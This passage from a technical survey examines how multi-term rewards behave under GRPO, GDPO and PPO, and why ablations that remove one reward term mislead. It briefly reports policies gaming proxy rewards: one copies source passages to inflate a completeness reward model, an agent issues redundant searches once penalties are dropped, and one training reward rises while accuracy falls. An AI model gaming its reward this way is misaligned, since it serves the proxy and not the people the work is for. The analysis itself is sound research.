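
A term's weight therefore has no effect when only that term varies within a group. This is always true in single-term runs, and it happens in full-reward runs whenever the other terms are tied. In Magistral's formula, language consistency adds 0.1 to the reward and correctness adds 0.9. If all four rollouts for an easy problem are correct and one of them mixes languages, the rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.0. Plain GRPO turns these into advantages of +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the fourth, and it would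 do the same if the language term added 1. As a model improves, more of its groups are entirely correct, so the minor terms gain influence even though their weights stay fixed.

The division also magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026), on training models that act over several steps, proves that the minimum error in GRPO's estimated update for a prompt grows as the variance of the prompt's rewards shrinks. If a judge model gives equally good answers slightly different scores, the division could therefore turn these arbitrary differences into full-sized advantages.

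### Normalising each term separately

The best-known proposal for changing how rewards are normalized is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), from the chip company NVIDIA. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) starts from the observation that GRPO loses information when it normalizes the total reward. With two rollouts and two reward terms that are each 0 or 1, totals of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts.) A rollout that beats the other on both terms therefore gets no more reinforcement than one that beats it on a single term.

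GDPO normalises each term within the group before adding them up:

Aᵢ = w₁(r₁ᵢ − μ₁)/σ₁ + … + wₙ(rₙᵢ − μₙ)/σₙ

Here μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of term k over the rollouts for that prompt. GDPO then normalises the sums again over the whole training batch, which keeps their size stable however many terms there are. Without this step, some runs failed to converge. In the example, totals of (0, 1) still give ±0.71, while (0, 2) now gives ±1.41.

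Part of what Liu and colleagues call collapse results from the designer's choice to add reward terms together. GRPO uses one number per rollout, so two captions with equal totals get the same advantage, as Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRLa*, an Apple paper on image captioning. One caption may be accurate but clumsy and the other fluent but vague, but a weighted sum treats them as equally good, so equal advantages are correct for that objective. GDPO effectively replaces each weight wₖ with wₖ/σₖ, recomputed for every prompt, so it trains towards a somewhat different objective.

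GDPO also doesn't remove every collapse. Liu and colleagues give the example of three rollouts that one term scores (1, 1, 0) and the other scores (0, 0, 1), so each rollout totals 1. Each term's normalised scores are non-zero, but they are exact opposites and cancel when added with equal weights. The advantages are therefore zero, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would make them non-zero.

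GDPO divides each reward term by its own standard deviation, so it penalizes a violation more heavily the rarer it is. Suppose eight of sixteen rollouts are correct, and only one, a correct one, exceeds a length limit. With equal weights, the long correct answer and each short wrong answer score 1 in total, so GRPO gives them the same advantage, −0.88. GDPO gives the long correct answer −2.87 and each short wrong answer −0.74 before the batch step, so it discourages the long correct answer almost four times as strongly.

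### The tool-calling experiment

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model has to name the right function and fill in its parameters. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models for 100 steps with four rollouts per prompt. The correctness term ranged from −3 to 3 and the format term was 0 or 1. They ran each method five times and averaged the scores on a public benchmark. The results for the model with 1.5 billion parameters were:

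| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

The third row is the most useful for interpreting ablations. This version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. According to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 uses such a variant. The model learned to call tools about as well as with plain GRPO, but it never produced the required format, even though the format term had the same weight in its reward.

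Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training, but ties in correctness are another plausible cause. The correctness term has six times the range of the format term, so the format term has little effect when correctness varies. When all four rollouts for a prompt are equally correct, plain GRPO scales the format term up to full strength, while the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation leaves it small.

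Ablating the format term would lead to opposite conclusions under the two algorithms. Under plain GRPO, removing it would probably lower compliance a great deal, since the starting model rarely used the format. Without the standard deviation, compliance is already zero with the term in place, so removing it couldn't lower compliance.

GDPO performed modestly better than GRPO. With the model with 3 billion parameters, it reached 40.87% accuracy, compared with 39.20% for GRPO, and 82.23% format compliance, compared with 81.64%.

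### Easy terms come first

The same paper trained three reasoning models on competition mathematics for 500 steps, with sixteen rollouts per problem. One reward term gave 1 for a correct answer, and the other gave 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Keeping a response short is much easier than solving the problem. On DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while the correctness score fell. The correctness score later recovered, more fully under GDPO. Under GRPO, it started to fall again after about 400 steps, while the longest responses grew sharply.

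Hu and colleagues' programming experiments show a similar gap between easy and hard terms. Their reward gives 0.25 for code that runs without errors and 0.60 for code that passes all tests. After GRPO training, the share of the smallest model's programs that ran without errors rose from 61.4% to 87.7%. The share that passed all tests rose only from 1.75% to 3.07%, even though that term had the larger weight.

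The order of learning makes the result of an ablation depend on when training stops. A researcher who compared runs with and without the length term at step 100 would measure correctness at its low point and might conclude that the length term reduces it permanently. How much correctness was lost by the end of training also depended on the algorithm. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the 1.5B model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. These figures don't isolate the effect of the length term, because the comparison lacks a run trained on correctness alone. With DeepSeek-R1-7B, GRPO was slightly more accurate than GDPO on two of the five benchmarks.

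Liu and colleagues then tested whether lowering the length weight would make the model prioritise length less. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with the correctness weight fixed at 1 and the length weight at 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. They repeated the sweep with a gated length term, which gave a reward only if the answer was both correct and short. The table gives the share of AIME responses longer than 4,000 tokens, which was 85.6% before training.

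| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

Without the gate, halving the weight barely changed response length, and even at 0.25 more than 95% of responses stayed under the limit. A researcher who tested only weights between 0.5 and 1 could conclude that the length term hardly affects response length, although the term had presumably caused most of the fall from 85.6%. Accuracy was more sensitive to the weight. Under GRPO, AIME accuracy rose each time the weight was lowered, from 50.2% at 1 to 53.3% at 0.25.

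Liu and colleagues attribute the flat response to the difference in difficulty, since the model maximises the easy term whatever its weight. Normalisation probably contributes as well. When every answer in a group is wrong, only length varies, and GRPO cancels the length weight completely. Hard problems produce many such groups. GDPO keeps the weight but magnifies rare violations, which also reduces the effect of lowering the weight.

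### What the gate changes

With the gated term, a short wrong answer earns nothing for being short. A group with no correct answers gives no signal about length, so the model can't earn the reward for short answers without solving problems. Correctness fell only slightly in early training, and both algorithms allowed more long responses.

Changing the weights also had a more predictable effect, as the table shows. Under GRPO, the share of long responses rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight fell. The paper also describes a steady rise under GDPO, but on AIME almost all of the increase came between weights of 1 and 0.75, and the share was nearly flat after that. On the easier MATH benchmark, the share changed gradually under both algorithms.

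The extra room for long responses raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO with a length weight of 1, and from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO. The gate thus changes how the same length weight affects both traits, so a sweep of one version of a length term gives little information about the other.

Other projects use gates or schedules to control the order of learning. Ye and colleagues reward fluent language only if a caption's length is within a set range relative to a reference caption. They chose this over a penalty proportional to the length ratio, which they say would draw the model towards the reference length too early and limit exploration. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, reward a model for summarising an image as a compact list of facts. Their length penalty starts at zero and grows over a warm-up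 period, so that the model learns to write a valid list before it has to shorten it. With such a schedule, the final weight applies for only part of the run, and an ablation that removes the term also removes the schedule.

### The same ablation under different algorithms

This example compares how three versions of the algorithm treat the same reward on a batch of two prompts with four rollouts each. Correctness has a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.2. The correctness scores are (1, 1, 0, 0) on the first prompt and (1, 1, 1, 1) on the second. The format scores are (1, 0, 1, 0) on both.

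| Algorithm | Push from format, mixed prompt | Push from format, all-correct prompt | Push from correctness, mixed prompt | The same, without format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GDPO | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.36 | 1.41 |

Under GRPO, the format term pushes as hard on the all-correct prompt as the correctness term does on the mixed one, although it has a fifth of the weight. The other two algorithms keep the intended ratio between the two terms, but GDPO does so here only because half the rollouts satisfy each term wherever that term varies. Removing the format term would therefore have its largest effect under GRPO, mostly on easy prompts.

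Real training runs show a similar dependence. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write code, with one term for the share of tests passed and a gated length term, and then repeated the training with a third term that paid for code without compilation or runtime errors. The two-term run is a leave-one-out run for this bug term. Subtracting its results from those of the three-term run gives the effect of the bug term under each algorithm, in percentage points:

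| Benchmark | Tests passed, GRPO | Tests passed, GDPO | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO | Buggy, GRPO | Buggy, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | +0.9 | −0.5 | +6.0 | +3.5 | −4.7 | −4.7 |
| CodeContests | +2.4 | −0.2 | +5.1 | +1.5 | −10.2 | −10.7 |
| Codeforces | +1.4 | −1.8 | −1.2 | −4.8 | −4.5 | −3.8 |
| Taco | −0.7 | −3.3 | +2.9 | −0.2 | −7.7 | −8.2 |

The bug term reduces buggy code by similar amounts under GRPO and GDPO, but its side effects differ. It appears to improve the pass rate on three of the four benchmarks under GRPO, but lowers it on all four under GDPO. It also appears to lengthen responses by 2.5 to 3.6 points more under GRPO than under GDPO. The paper gives one figure per configuration, so some of the smaller differences may be noise, but the gap in length has the same sign on every benchmark. Ablation seems more reliable for traits that a term rewards directly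 than for traits it affects indirectly.

### Later tests of GDPO

Several papers have since tried GDPO on other tasks, with mixed results. Ye and colleagues report that it improved captioning over plain GRPO, and Chen and colleagues report an average gain of 2% in accuracy on questions about images. *Two is better than one* (2026) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on signals from the model itself, such as its certainty, instead of checked answers. It compares separate and joint normalisation with the same prompts, optimiser and random seeds. Accuracy held its peak through training with separate normalisation, but peaked early and drifted down with joint normalisation. The paper attributes the decline to implicit reweighting of the terms. This supports the view that GRPO changes a designer's weights, at least for that pair of terms.

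Hu and colleagues found a smaller advantage. They trained four sizes of a coding model on a reward with seven terms and averaged the share of problems solved across four benchmarks.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5B | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3B | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7B | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO and GRPO performed equally well in models of up to 3 billion parameters, and GDPO did better only at 7 billion. Hu and colleagues' own method, CorrGRPO, keeps GRPO's sum of terms but replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations, which don't depend on the scale of each term. Rescaling all the weights therefore changes the advantages under CorrGRPO but not under GRPO. Hu and colleagues also describe RDPO, which removes the correlations between terms before adding them. Under a method like this,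 dropping one reward term changes how the algorithm transforms the others.

*What Broke & Why*, a summary of run logs, is the most negative report. None of its four variants of GDPO beat a baseline that put the extra terms behind a correctness gate in a single reward. According to the logs, the first variant failed because it gave all five of its terms the same spread, which diluted the correctness term. This is weak evidence about GDPO itself, because one run ran out of memory at about step 213 and others combined GDPO with further changes to the reward. The report recommends keeping correctness dominant and ungated, and gating every other term behind it.

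### Zero weights and equal shares

Researchers who remove a term also have to decide what to do with its weight. *ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains models to write structured reasoning, with four terms weighted 0.25 each, for correctness, section tags, references to earlier sections and stated confidence. The simplest way to remove a term from such a reward is to set its weight to zero, which leaves the others at 0.25 and lowers the highest possible total to 0.75. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) instead increases the remaining weights. Its reward is the mean of three terms, for correctness, coverage of the evidence and the direction of the reasoning. When either of the last two is removed, the weights of the remaining terms rise from one third to 0.5 each.

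Under plain GRPO, keeping the two remaining reward terms at one third each gives the same advantages as raising them to one half each, because the increase multiplies the whole reward by 1.5 and normalisation cancels that factor. GDPO's batch step cancels it too. The choice matters in algorithms that don't cancel the factor. In PPO-style training with the KL penalty inside the reward, raising the weights to one half would have the same effect as cutting β by a third. In GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, it would also make the reward count 1.5 times as much relative to any KL penalty.

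If the original weights are unequal, removing a term and giving the remaining terms equal shares changes the experiment under every training algorithm. Suppose the reward is a plain sum with weights of 0.9 for correctness, 0.1 for format and 0.1 for language. Setting the language weight to zero leaves correctness with nine times the weight of format, but equal shares would give them the same weight. Any change in the model's behaviour could then come from the larger format weight. Dividing the freed weight in proportion to the existing weights avoids this, and gives the same result as equal shares when the starting weights are equal.

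Neither habit keeps the push from the remaining terms constant under GRPO. If the terms are uncorrelated and vary equally, removing one of three strengthens the push from each of the other two by 22%, and removing one of four strengthens the push from each of the other three by 15%. A researcher could prevent this by continuing to score the removed term and including it in the standard deviation, but leaving it out of the sum that the algorithm normalises. In the four-rollout example, the push from correctness would then stay at 0.71 when format is removed. The other weights should then stay unchanged, because the fixed standard deviation no longer cancels a change of scale.

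## Experiments that remove one term at a time

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used three reward models to train a model to answer questions from supplied passages, then removed each reward model in turn. Their experiment shows how much a leave-one-out result can depend on the remaining terms and on which score the researchers compare.

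### Three reward models that pull against each other

Wu and colleagues had people mark errors in the model's answers, then trained one reward model for each kind of error. The relevance model gives each clause −1 if it finds irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text there, and +1 otherwise. The factuality model scores each sentence in the same way for factual errors, and the completeness model gives one score to the whole answer. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. They used PPO with a KL penalty to train T5-large, a small language model that had already learned the task from 1,000 written answers. All reported scores are averages over three independent runs.

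| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Overlap with reference answer | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 43.13 | 96.7 |
| All three terms | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 44.29 | 101.8 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179.3 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78.1 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.61 | 93.9 |

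Relevance and factuality are the shares of clauses or sentences that the reward model judged free of errors. Each removal lowered the score of the missing term and raised at least one other score. Without the relevance term, completeness nearly tripled and answers became 76% longer, because the model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality term, the model answered briefly, ignored the passages and invented facts. Wu and colleagues conclude that the terms compete. The relevance term discourages background material from the passages, while the other two terms reward it. Answer length changed more than almost any other measure, although no term scored it.

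A before-and-after comparison would have missed most of this, because relevance was 0.514 before training and 0.516 after it. The leave-one-out run shows that the relevance term was offsetting the other two terms, which cut relevance by half on their own.

Leave-one-out experiments can also show that a trait depends more on another term than on the one designed to produce it. Removing the completeness term lowered completeness by 0.143, but removing the factuality term lowered it by 0.443, about three times as much, presumably because the factuality term kept the model using the passages.

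The starting model's scores let us check whether the terms interact. If the three terms acted independently, the losses from removing each one would add up to the total gain from training. For factuality, the losses are 0.054, 0.185 and 0.026, a total of 0.265, but the gain from training was 0.090. For length, the three differences add up to a reduction of 46.0, but training increased length by 5.1. GRPO's group normalisation can't explain these gaps, since PPO doesn't use it.

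Wu and colleagues also trained models with the relevance weight at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 raised factuality on the test set from 0.816 to 0.860, but removing the term lowered factuality on the development set from 0.825 to 0.771. A plausible reason is that quoting the passages a little more improves accuracy, while unlimited copying produces text that the factuality model scores lower.

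The scores need some caution because the reward models that trained the policy also graded it. In each leave-one-out run, only the removed model's score is independent of the training. The completeness score of 0.742 is a proxy that the policy was trained to raise. Overlap with human reference answers fell from 44.29 to 38.52 in the same run, which suggests that the completeness model scored copied text too highly. Human raters compared the full-reward model with other systems, but not with the ablated versions.

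### Five terms for calling tools

Recent experiments have more terms and usually measure task success. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, an IBM paper, trained models to complete tasks by calling software tools in several steps. Their reward has five terms:

- validity (weight 0.5), for calls that are well formed and run without error;
- coverage (0.5), for making all the required calls in the right order;
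- tool name (0.2), for choosing tools that appear in the reference solution;
- efficiency (0.15), a penalty for calls beyond a budget;
- argument values (0.1), for filling in the same values as the reference solution.

Each experiment retrained Qwen3-4B for 350 GRPO steps with a different reward term set to zero. With the full reward, the model scored 29.0 on BFCL Multi-Turn, which tests multi-step function calling; 28.6 on τ²-bench, in which the model serves a simulated customer; and 78.2 on T-Eval, which tests six separate tool-use skills. The table gives the change from those scores.

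| Removed from the reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | −5.2 | +2.1 | −3.4 |
| Coverage | −2.4 | +0.4 | −1.5 |
| Efficiency | −4.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| Tool name | −6.0 | −0.8 | −2.4 |
| Argument values | +1.6 | −4.2 | −0.6 |
| Everything (starting model) | −10.2 | −3.6 | −1.5 |

Whether a term seems to help or hurt depends on the benchmark. A developer would drop the argument term based on BFCL alone, but the validity term based on τ²-bench alone. Elsewhere in the paper, Abdelaziz and colleagues write that the argument term consistently improves all three benchmarks at this weight, which doesn't fit the +1.6 change on BFCL when the term is removed. They attribute that increase to the model calling tools more aggressively without the term. Counting tool calls would test this claim about the model's behaviour, but they report only benchmark scores for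 the ablation.

Overlap between the terms makes the comparison harder to interpret. Removing the coverage term lowered the BFCL score by 2.4 points, and removing the tool-name term lowered it by 6.0, although coverage has two and a half times the weight. This doesn't show that choosing the right tool matters more than completing the task, because coverage counts a call only if it has the right tool name, so the two terms partly reward the same thing. When one is removed, the other still trains the model to choose the right tools, so removing them one at a time understates their combined effect.

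The measured effect of a reward term also depends on what replaces it. The efficiency term normally penalises calls beyond a budget of 1.5 times the number in the reference solution, rounded up. In a sixth variant, the researchers penalised every call beyond the reference number. This lowered the BFCL score by 6.6 points, more than removing the penalty did. According to the paper's summary, the efficiency penalty, with its adjustable budget, accounts for about nine points across the three benchmarks "when removed", but that figure comes from the stricter variant. Removing the penalty itself lowered scores by 5.7 points.

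Abdelaziz and colleagues also repeated the training on data generated by a different model, which gives a rough measure of noise. The BFCL score of Qwen3-4B fell by 6.4 points, and they describe the results as within noise. None of the five removals changed the BFCL score by as much. The argument term's effect on τ²-bench is more likely to be real, because the same change of training data changed that score by only 0.4.

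### Two terms that work only together

Salimi and colleagues kept the correctness term in every run and tried all four combinations of including or removing the other two terms, evidence coverage and direction (whether the model argues from evidence to explanation). This design shows directly how the terms interact. The table gives the average gain over the starting model, in percentage points, on 11 tasks not included in training.

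| Reward | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 5.91 | 3.77 |
| Correctness and coverage | 6.37 | 4.29 |
| Correctness and direction | 6.26 | 3.93 |
| All three | 8.15 | 7.31 |

On the DeepSeek model, adding the direction term to correctness improved accuracy by 0.16 points, while removing it from the full reward lowered accuracy by 3.02 points. Both are valid measurements of the same term, yet they differ by a factor of almost twenty. Adding the two reasoning terms together improved accuracy by 3.54 points, but their separate gains sum to only 0.68, so the interaction between them was 2.86 points. On Qwen3-4B, the interaction was 1.43 points.

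Results on individual tasks can be stranger than the averages. On ART, a test in which the model picks the more plausible explanation of two events, Qwen3-4B scored 71.75% after training on correctness alone. Adding coverage lowered this to 69.50%, and adding direction lowered it to 67.00%, but adding both raised it to 72.25%. A leave-one-out study would show that removing either term lowers the score by several points, although removing both lowers it by half a point. Some of this variation is probably noise. The ART scores are all multiples of 0.25%, so the test probably has 400 questions. With that many questions, a score near 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points either way.

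Salimi and colleagues also used a judge model to measure habits in the DeepSeek model's reasoning. Training with the full reward produced more rejected alternatives per response than training on correctness alone (1.29 against 0.97) and more hedging (1.37 against 0.92). The starting model's hedging score was 0.87, so almost all the increase depended on the two reasoning terms, neither of which mentions uncertainty. The researchers had chosen these terms partly because they seemed hard to satisfy by hedging or by writing more. They interpret the extra hedging as the model acknowledging real uncertainty. They may be right, but the comparison can't distinguish this from a habit of cautious phrasing that the judge happened to reward. They didn't report these habits for the runs with only one reasoning term, so the increase can't be attributed to either term alone.

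### When the trait survives its own term

Sun and colleagues removed two of the four terms in their reward for structured reasoning, one at a time. One term rewarded referring back to earlier sections of the response, and the other rewarded stated confidence that matched whether the answer was correct. The tests measured accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

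| Benchmark | Accuracy, all terms | Accuracy, no references | Accuracy, no confidence | Calibration error, all terms | Calibration error, no references | Calibration error, no confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 29.3% | 28.0% | 30.0% | 0.305 | 0.313 | 0.116 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 25.5% | 22.3% | 24.6% | 0.279 | 0.400 | 0.140 |
| MATH-500 | 83.8% | 81.8% | 83.6% | 0.080 | 0.108 | 0.136 |
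| GSM8K | 84.1% | 81.5% | 82.4% | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.070 |

Without the confidence term, the model was better calibrated on three of the four benchmarks, so the term appears to have harmed the calibration it was meant to improve. Sun and colleagues report that removing it worsened calibration, but their figures support this only for MATH-500. They conclude that the terms work best together. The evidence points that way for the reference term, because without it accuracy fell and calibration error rose on every benchmark.

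The model also went on stating its confidence in at least 99.5% of responses after the researchers removed the term that rewarded it. Two other parts of the training could explain this. The model had already been trained on thousands of example responses in this format before reinforcement learning began, and a separate term for section tags still rewarded only responses that contained the self-assessment section, where the confidence appears. The confidence term was therefore unnecessary for this habit in this setting, but it might still produce the habit in a model that lacked it.

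One test measures how often the model admits to using a hint, which none of the four terms rewards. The researchers asked each question twice, the second time adding that a professor had indicated the correct answer. They counted how often the model admitted using the hint in cases where it turned a wrong answer into a right one. Without the reference term, the rate fell from 86.3% to 79.5% on GPQA-Diamond and from 73.3% to 67.7% on AIME, and rose from 74.9% to 79.3% on GSM8K. The paper attributes these admissions partly to a section of the response where the model lists all the facts it was given before it reasons. That seems reasonable, since the rate stayed high in every variant, but it also means the supervised examples may have produced much of this behaviour before any reward term applied. A leave-one-out run can't detect this because it varies only the reward.

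The readability results are less useful. A judge model "clearly" preferred the full-reward model's reasoning to a plain baseline in 64.6% of cases, against 61.0% without the reference term and 51.2% without the confidence term. But the paper's text says that removing the reference term did the most damage, and the percentages for the two ablated models add up to 106% and 93%, so the table probably contains an error.

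### Removing several terms at once

When reward terms may duplicate each other, a researcher can remove the whole group at once. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes such an experiment on a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia. The main term scores the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. The auxiliary terms reward answers that use the retrieved text and penalise the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed calls. A gate multiplies the auxiliary terms by a factor that rises smoothly from 0 for a wrong answer to 0.73 for a perfect one.

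| Change to the reward | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all four auxiliary terms | Collapse, with repeated searches | Stopped near step 600 |
| Keep all terms, remove the gate | Training continued, but results were worse and declined | Finished |
| Replace the gate with a constant factor | Ranked worst of the changes to the reward's structure | Finished |
| Remove the term for using retrieved text | Seemed to matter | Ran out of memory near step 618 |
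| Remove the penalty for searches | No conclusion | Paused near step 250 |
| Remove the penalty for repeated queries | None yet | Queued |

Verma labels the last three runs incomplete and treats their implications as hypotheses. The table has no run without the penalty for malformed calls.

Removing all four auxiliary terms gives the clearest example in this group of a trait appearing when terms are removed. Rewarded only for its answer, the agent searched far more than it needed to, often with nearly identical queries, and accuracy didn't improve. Verma reasons that extra searches occasionally help and rarely hurt, so the agent drifts towards them unless something penalises them. The experiment links the excess searching to the loss of the four terms as a group, but not to the loss of the search penalty in particular, because the same run also dropped the penalty for repeated queries and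 the run that would have separated the two stopped early.

Verma's second explanation for the collapse is that a single term moves the policy in one direction, and the policy stops improving once it has learned what it can from that term. With several unrelated terms, this is unlikely to happen for all of them at the same time. The explanation fits the way GRPO works, since a group of rollouts with equal rewards gives no training signal. But the runs don't test it, and a test would need auxiliary terms that add variety without penalising searches.

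The version without a gate, a plain sum of the five terms, is harder to classify. The summary of ablations lists it as surviving, but an earlier chapter describes a plain-sum run in which the training reward climbed to about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy fell from roughly 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000. That run collapsed at step 1,302, and again at step 1,416 after Verma doubled the maximum response length. Whether a plain sum survives seems to depend on how long training lasts. The run without auxiliary terms stopped near step 600, before the plain sum had failed, so the two runs don't share an endpoint.

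### Noise, repeated runs and cost

Verma's book reports measurement error in its own evaluations. Early comparisons of saved versions of the agent used about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a 95% margin of error of ±16.3 points for an accuracy near 50%. When Verma re-evaluated one version on 500 questions per dataset, its score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 66.7% to 55.6%. With 500 questions, the margin is ±4.4 points for one model and about ±6.2 points for the difference between two models tested on separate samples. Testing both models on the same questions would usually narrow the margin for the difference. Two evaluations of the same model, each with 500 questions per dataset, still gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma hasn't established which is right. Possible causes of the discrepancy include differences in the answer-extraction code and in the description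 of the search tool.

A larger test set reduces only the error from the choice of questions. Measuring the randomness in training requires repeating it with different random seeds. Wu and colleagues repeated their runs three times, while Abdelaziz and colleagues and Salimi and colleagues give a single figure for each variant. Sun and colleagues give standard deviations, but these appear to come from testing one trained model ten times. On GSM8K, for example, removing the reference term lowers the score by 2.6 points, and the standard deviation is about 0.6 points. Variation between repeated tests can't account for that drop, but variation between training runs might.

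Noise in the full-reward run is especially damaging because every leave-one-out loss uses its score. If that run happened to go well, every term looks more necessary than it is. In the tool-calling experiment, the five losses on BFCL add up to 16.0 points, against a total gain of 10.2. The excess could come from interactions between terms, but it would also disappear if luck had raised the full-reward score by 1.45 points. On T-Eval, removing any one of the validity, efficiency and tool-name terms left the model below its untrained score, which is hard to explain without strong interactions or a lot of noise.

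Tuning, like luck, can make the full reward look better than its ablated versions. Developers choose the learning rate and weights for the full reward, then reuse them for the ablated versions. Abdelaziz and colleagues chose each model's learning rate from a small set of values and kept the argument weight at 0.1 after finding that much higher and much lower weights helped less. An ablated version might have done better with its own settings. Tuning each variant separately would be fairer but would take more runs.

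If only a few extra runs are possible, repeating the full-reward run helps most because it improves every comparison. Sun and colleagues report that one GRPO run takes about two days even on their smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, so they ablated only that model and only two of the four reward terms. On the same hardware, running the full reward and each of the four single-term removals three times would take about 30 days, and testing every combination of terms three times would take about 90. Salimi and colleagues ran their ablations on two of their four models, and Abdelaziz and colleagues on the smallest of theirs.

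Results from a small model may not apply to a larger one, or even to another model of similar size. Abdelaziz and colleagues trained four models on the same reward, which raised BFCL scores by 10.2 points for Qwen3-4B, 3.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.9 for Qwen3-8B and 0.1 for Granite-4.1-8B. Their ablation used Qwen3-4B, the model that gained the most. The contributions it measured for each term can't describe what those terms did on Granite, where the whole reward added 0.1 points.

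## Experiments on language-consistency rewards

A model's reasoning language is convenient to study because a program can detect it in any response. Several groups have trained the same model with and without a reward term for language consistency.

### How the habit arises

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its first reasoning models, describes R1-Zero, which the company trained with rewards only for correct answers and valid formatting. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. *Magistral* reports that some responses in Mistral's early runs mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. These responses were coherent, but Mistral considered them undesirable for users.

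A related behaviour is switching languages completely, for example by reasoning in English about a question in Japanese. Researchers often count both behaviours as language inconsistency, but a result about one may not apply to the other.

None of these rewards measured which language the model used. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model, which had learned from text in several languages, mainly English and Chinese. This explains why the model can mix languages, but not why the habit would grow during reinforcement learning. One possible reason, based on the covariance rule, is that a reward for correctness makes responses in English more common if they are correct more often.

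Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly tested a language-consistency reward in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on worked solutions, including 10,000 in each of French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. They then ran GRPO with a reward for correctness alone, and again with a bonus of 0.1 for responses in the question's language. The table shows their results on MMATH, a multilingual set of competition mathematics problems, averaged over the five languages.

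| Training | Reasoning steps in the question's language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 82.9% | 20.6% |
| Correctness reward | 1.0% | 32.9% |
| Correctness reward and language bonus | 93.3% | 26.8% |

The correctness reward made the model almost entirely stop using the question's language. The language-consistency bonus prevented this but lowered accuracy by 6.1 points.

The drift doesn't always happen. In *AdaMame*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs and fine-tuned it on reasoning in the same five languages. After GRPO on correctness alone, its language score rose from 77.6% to 80.1%. Adding a language term raised the score only to 80.6%, and accuracy barely changed. After fine-tuning, the model already solved more problems in the five languages (65.3%) than in the others tested (58.3%), so switching may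 have offered little gain. The reinforcement learning was also short, with only 5,000 problems.

### DeepSeek's ablation

For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a reward term equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. To test it, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter distilled model with and without the term. Language consistency declined gradually during training unless the term was included, in which case it stayed stable. Performance with the term was comparable on mathematics and slightly worse on coding. DeepSeek published these results as curves for a single model, far smaller than R1.

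The experiment shows that the language-consistency term suppresses inconsistency in this model. It doesn't identify the cause, which must be something the two runs share, such as the multilingual base model, the other reward terms or the prompts. DeepSeek also reports that language mixing is especially common when the training prompts involve several languages.

Mistral's results are harder to attribute to a single reward term because Mistral made three changes. It added the 0.1 bonus, translated 10% of its English problems into six languages, and told the model in the system prompt to write in the user's language. *Magistral* reports that these changes were enough for the model to follow the user's language closely, and the model could also reason in languages outside the six. The translated problems or the instruction may account for part of this result.

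### How much a correct answer in English earns

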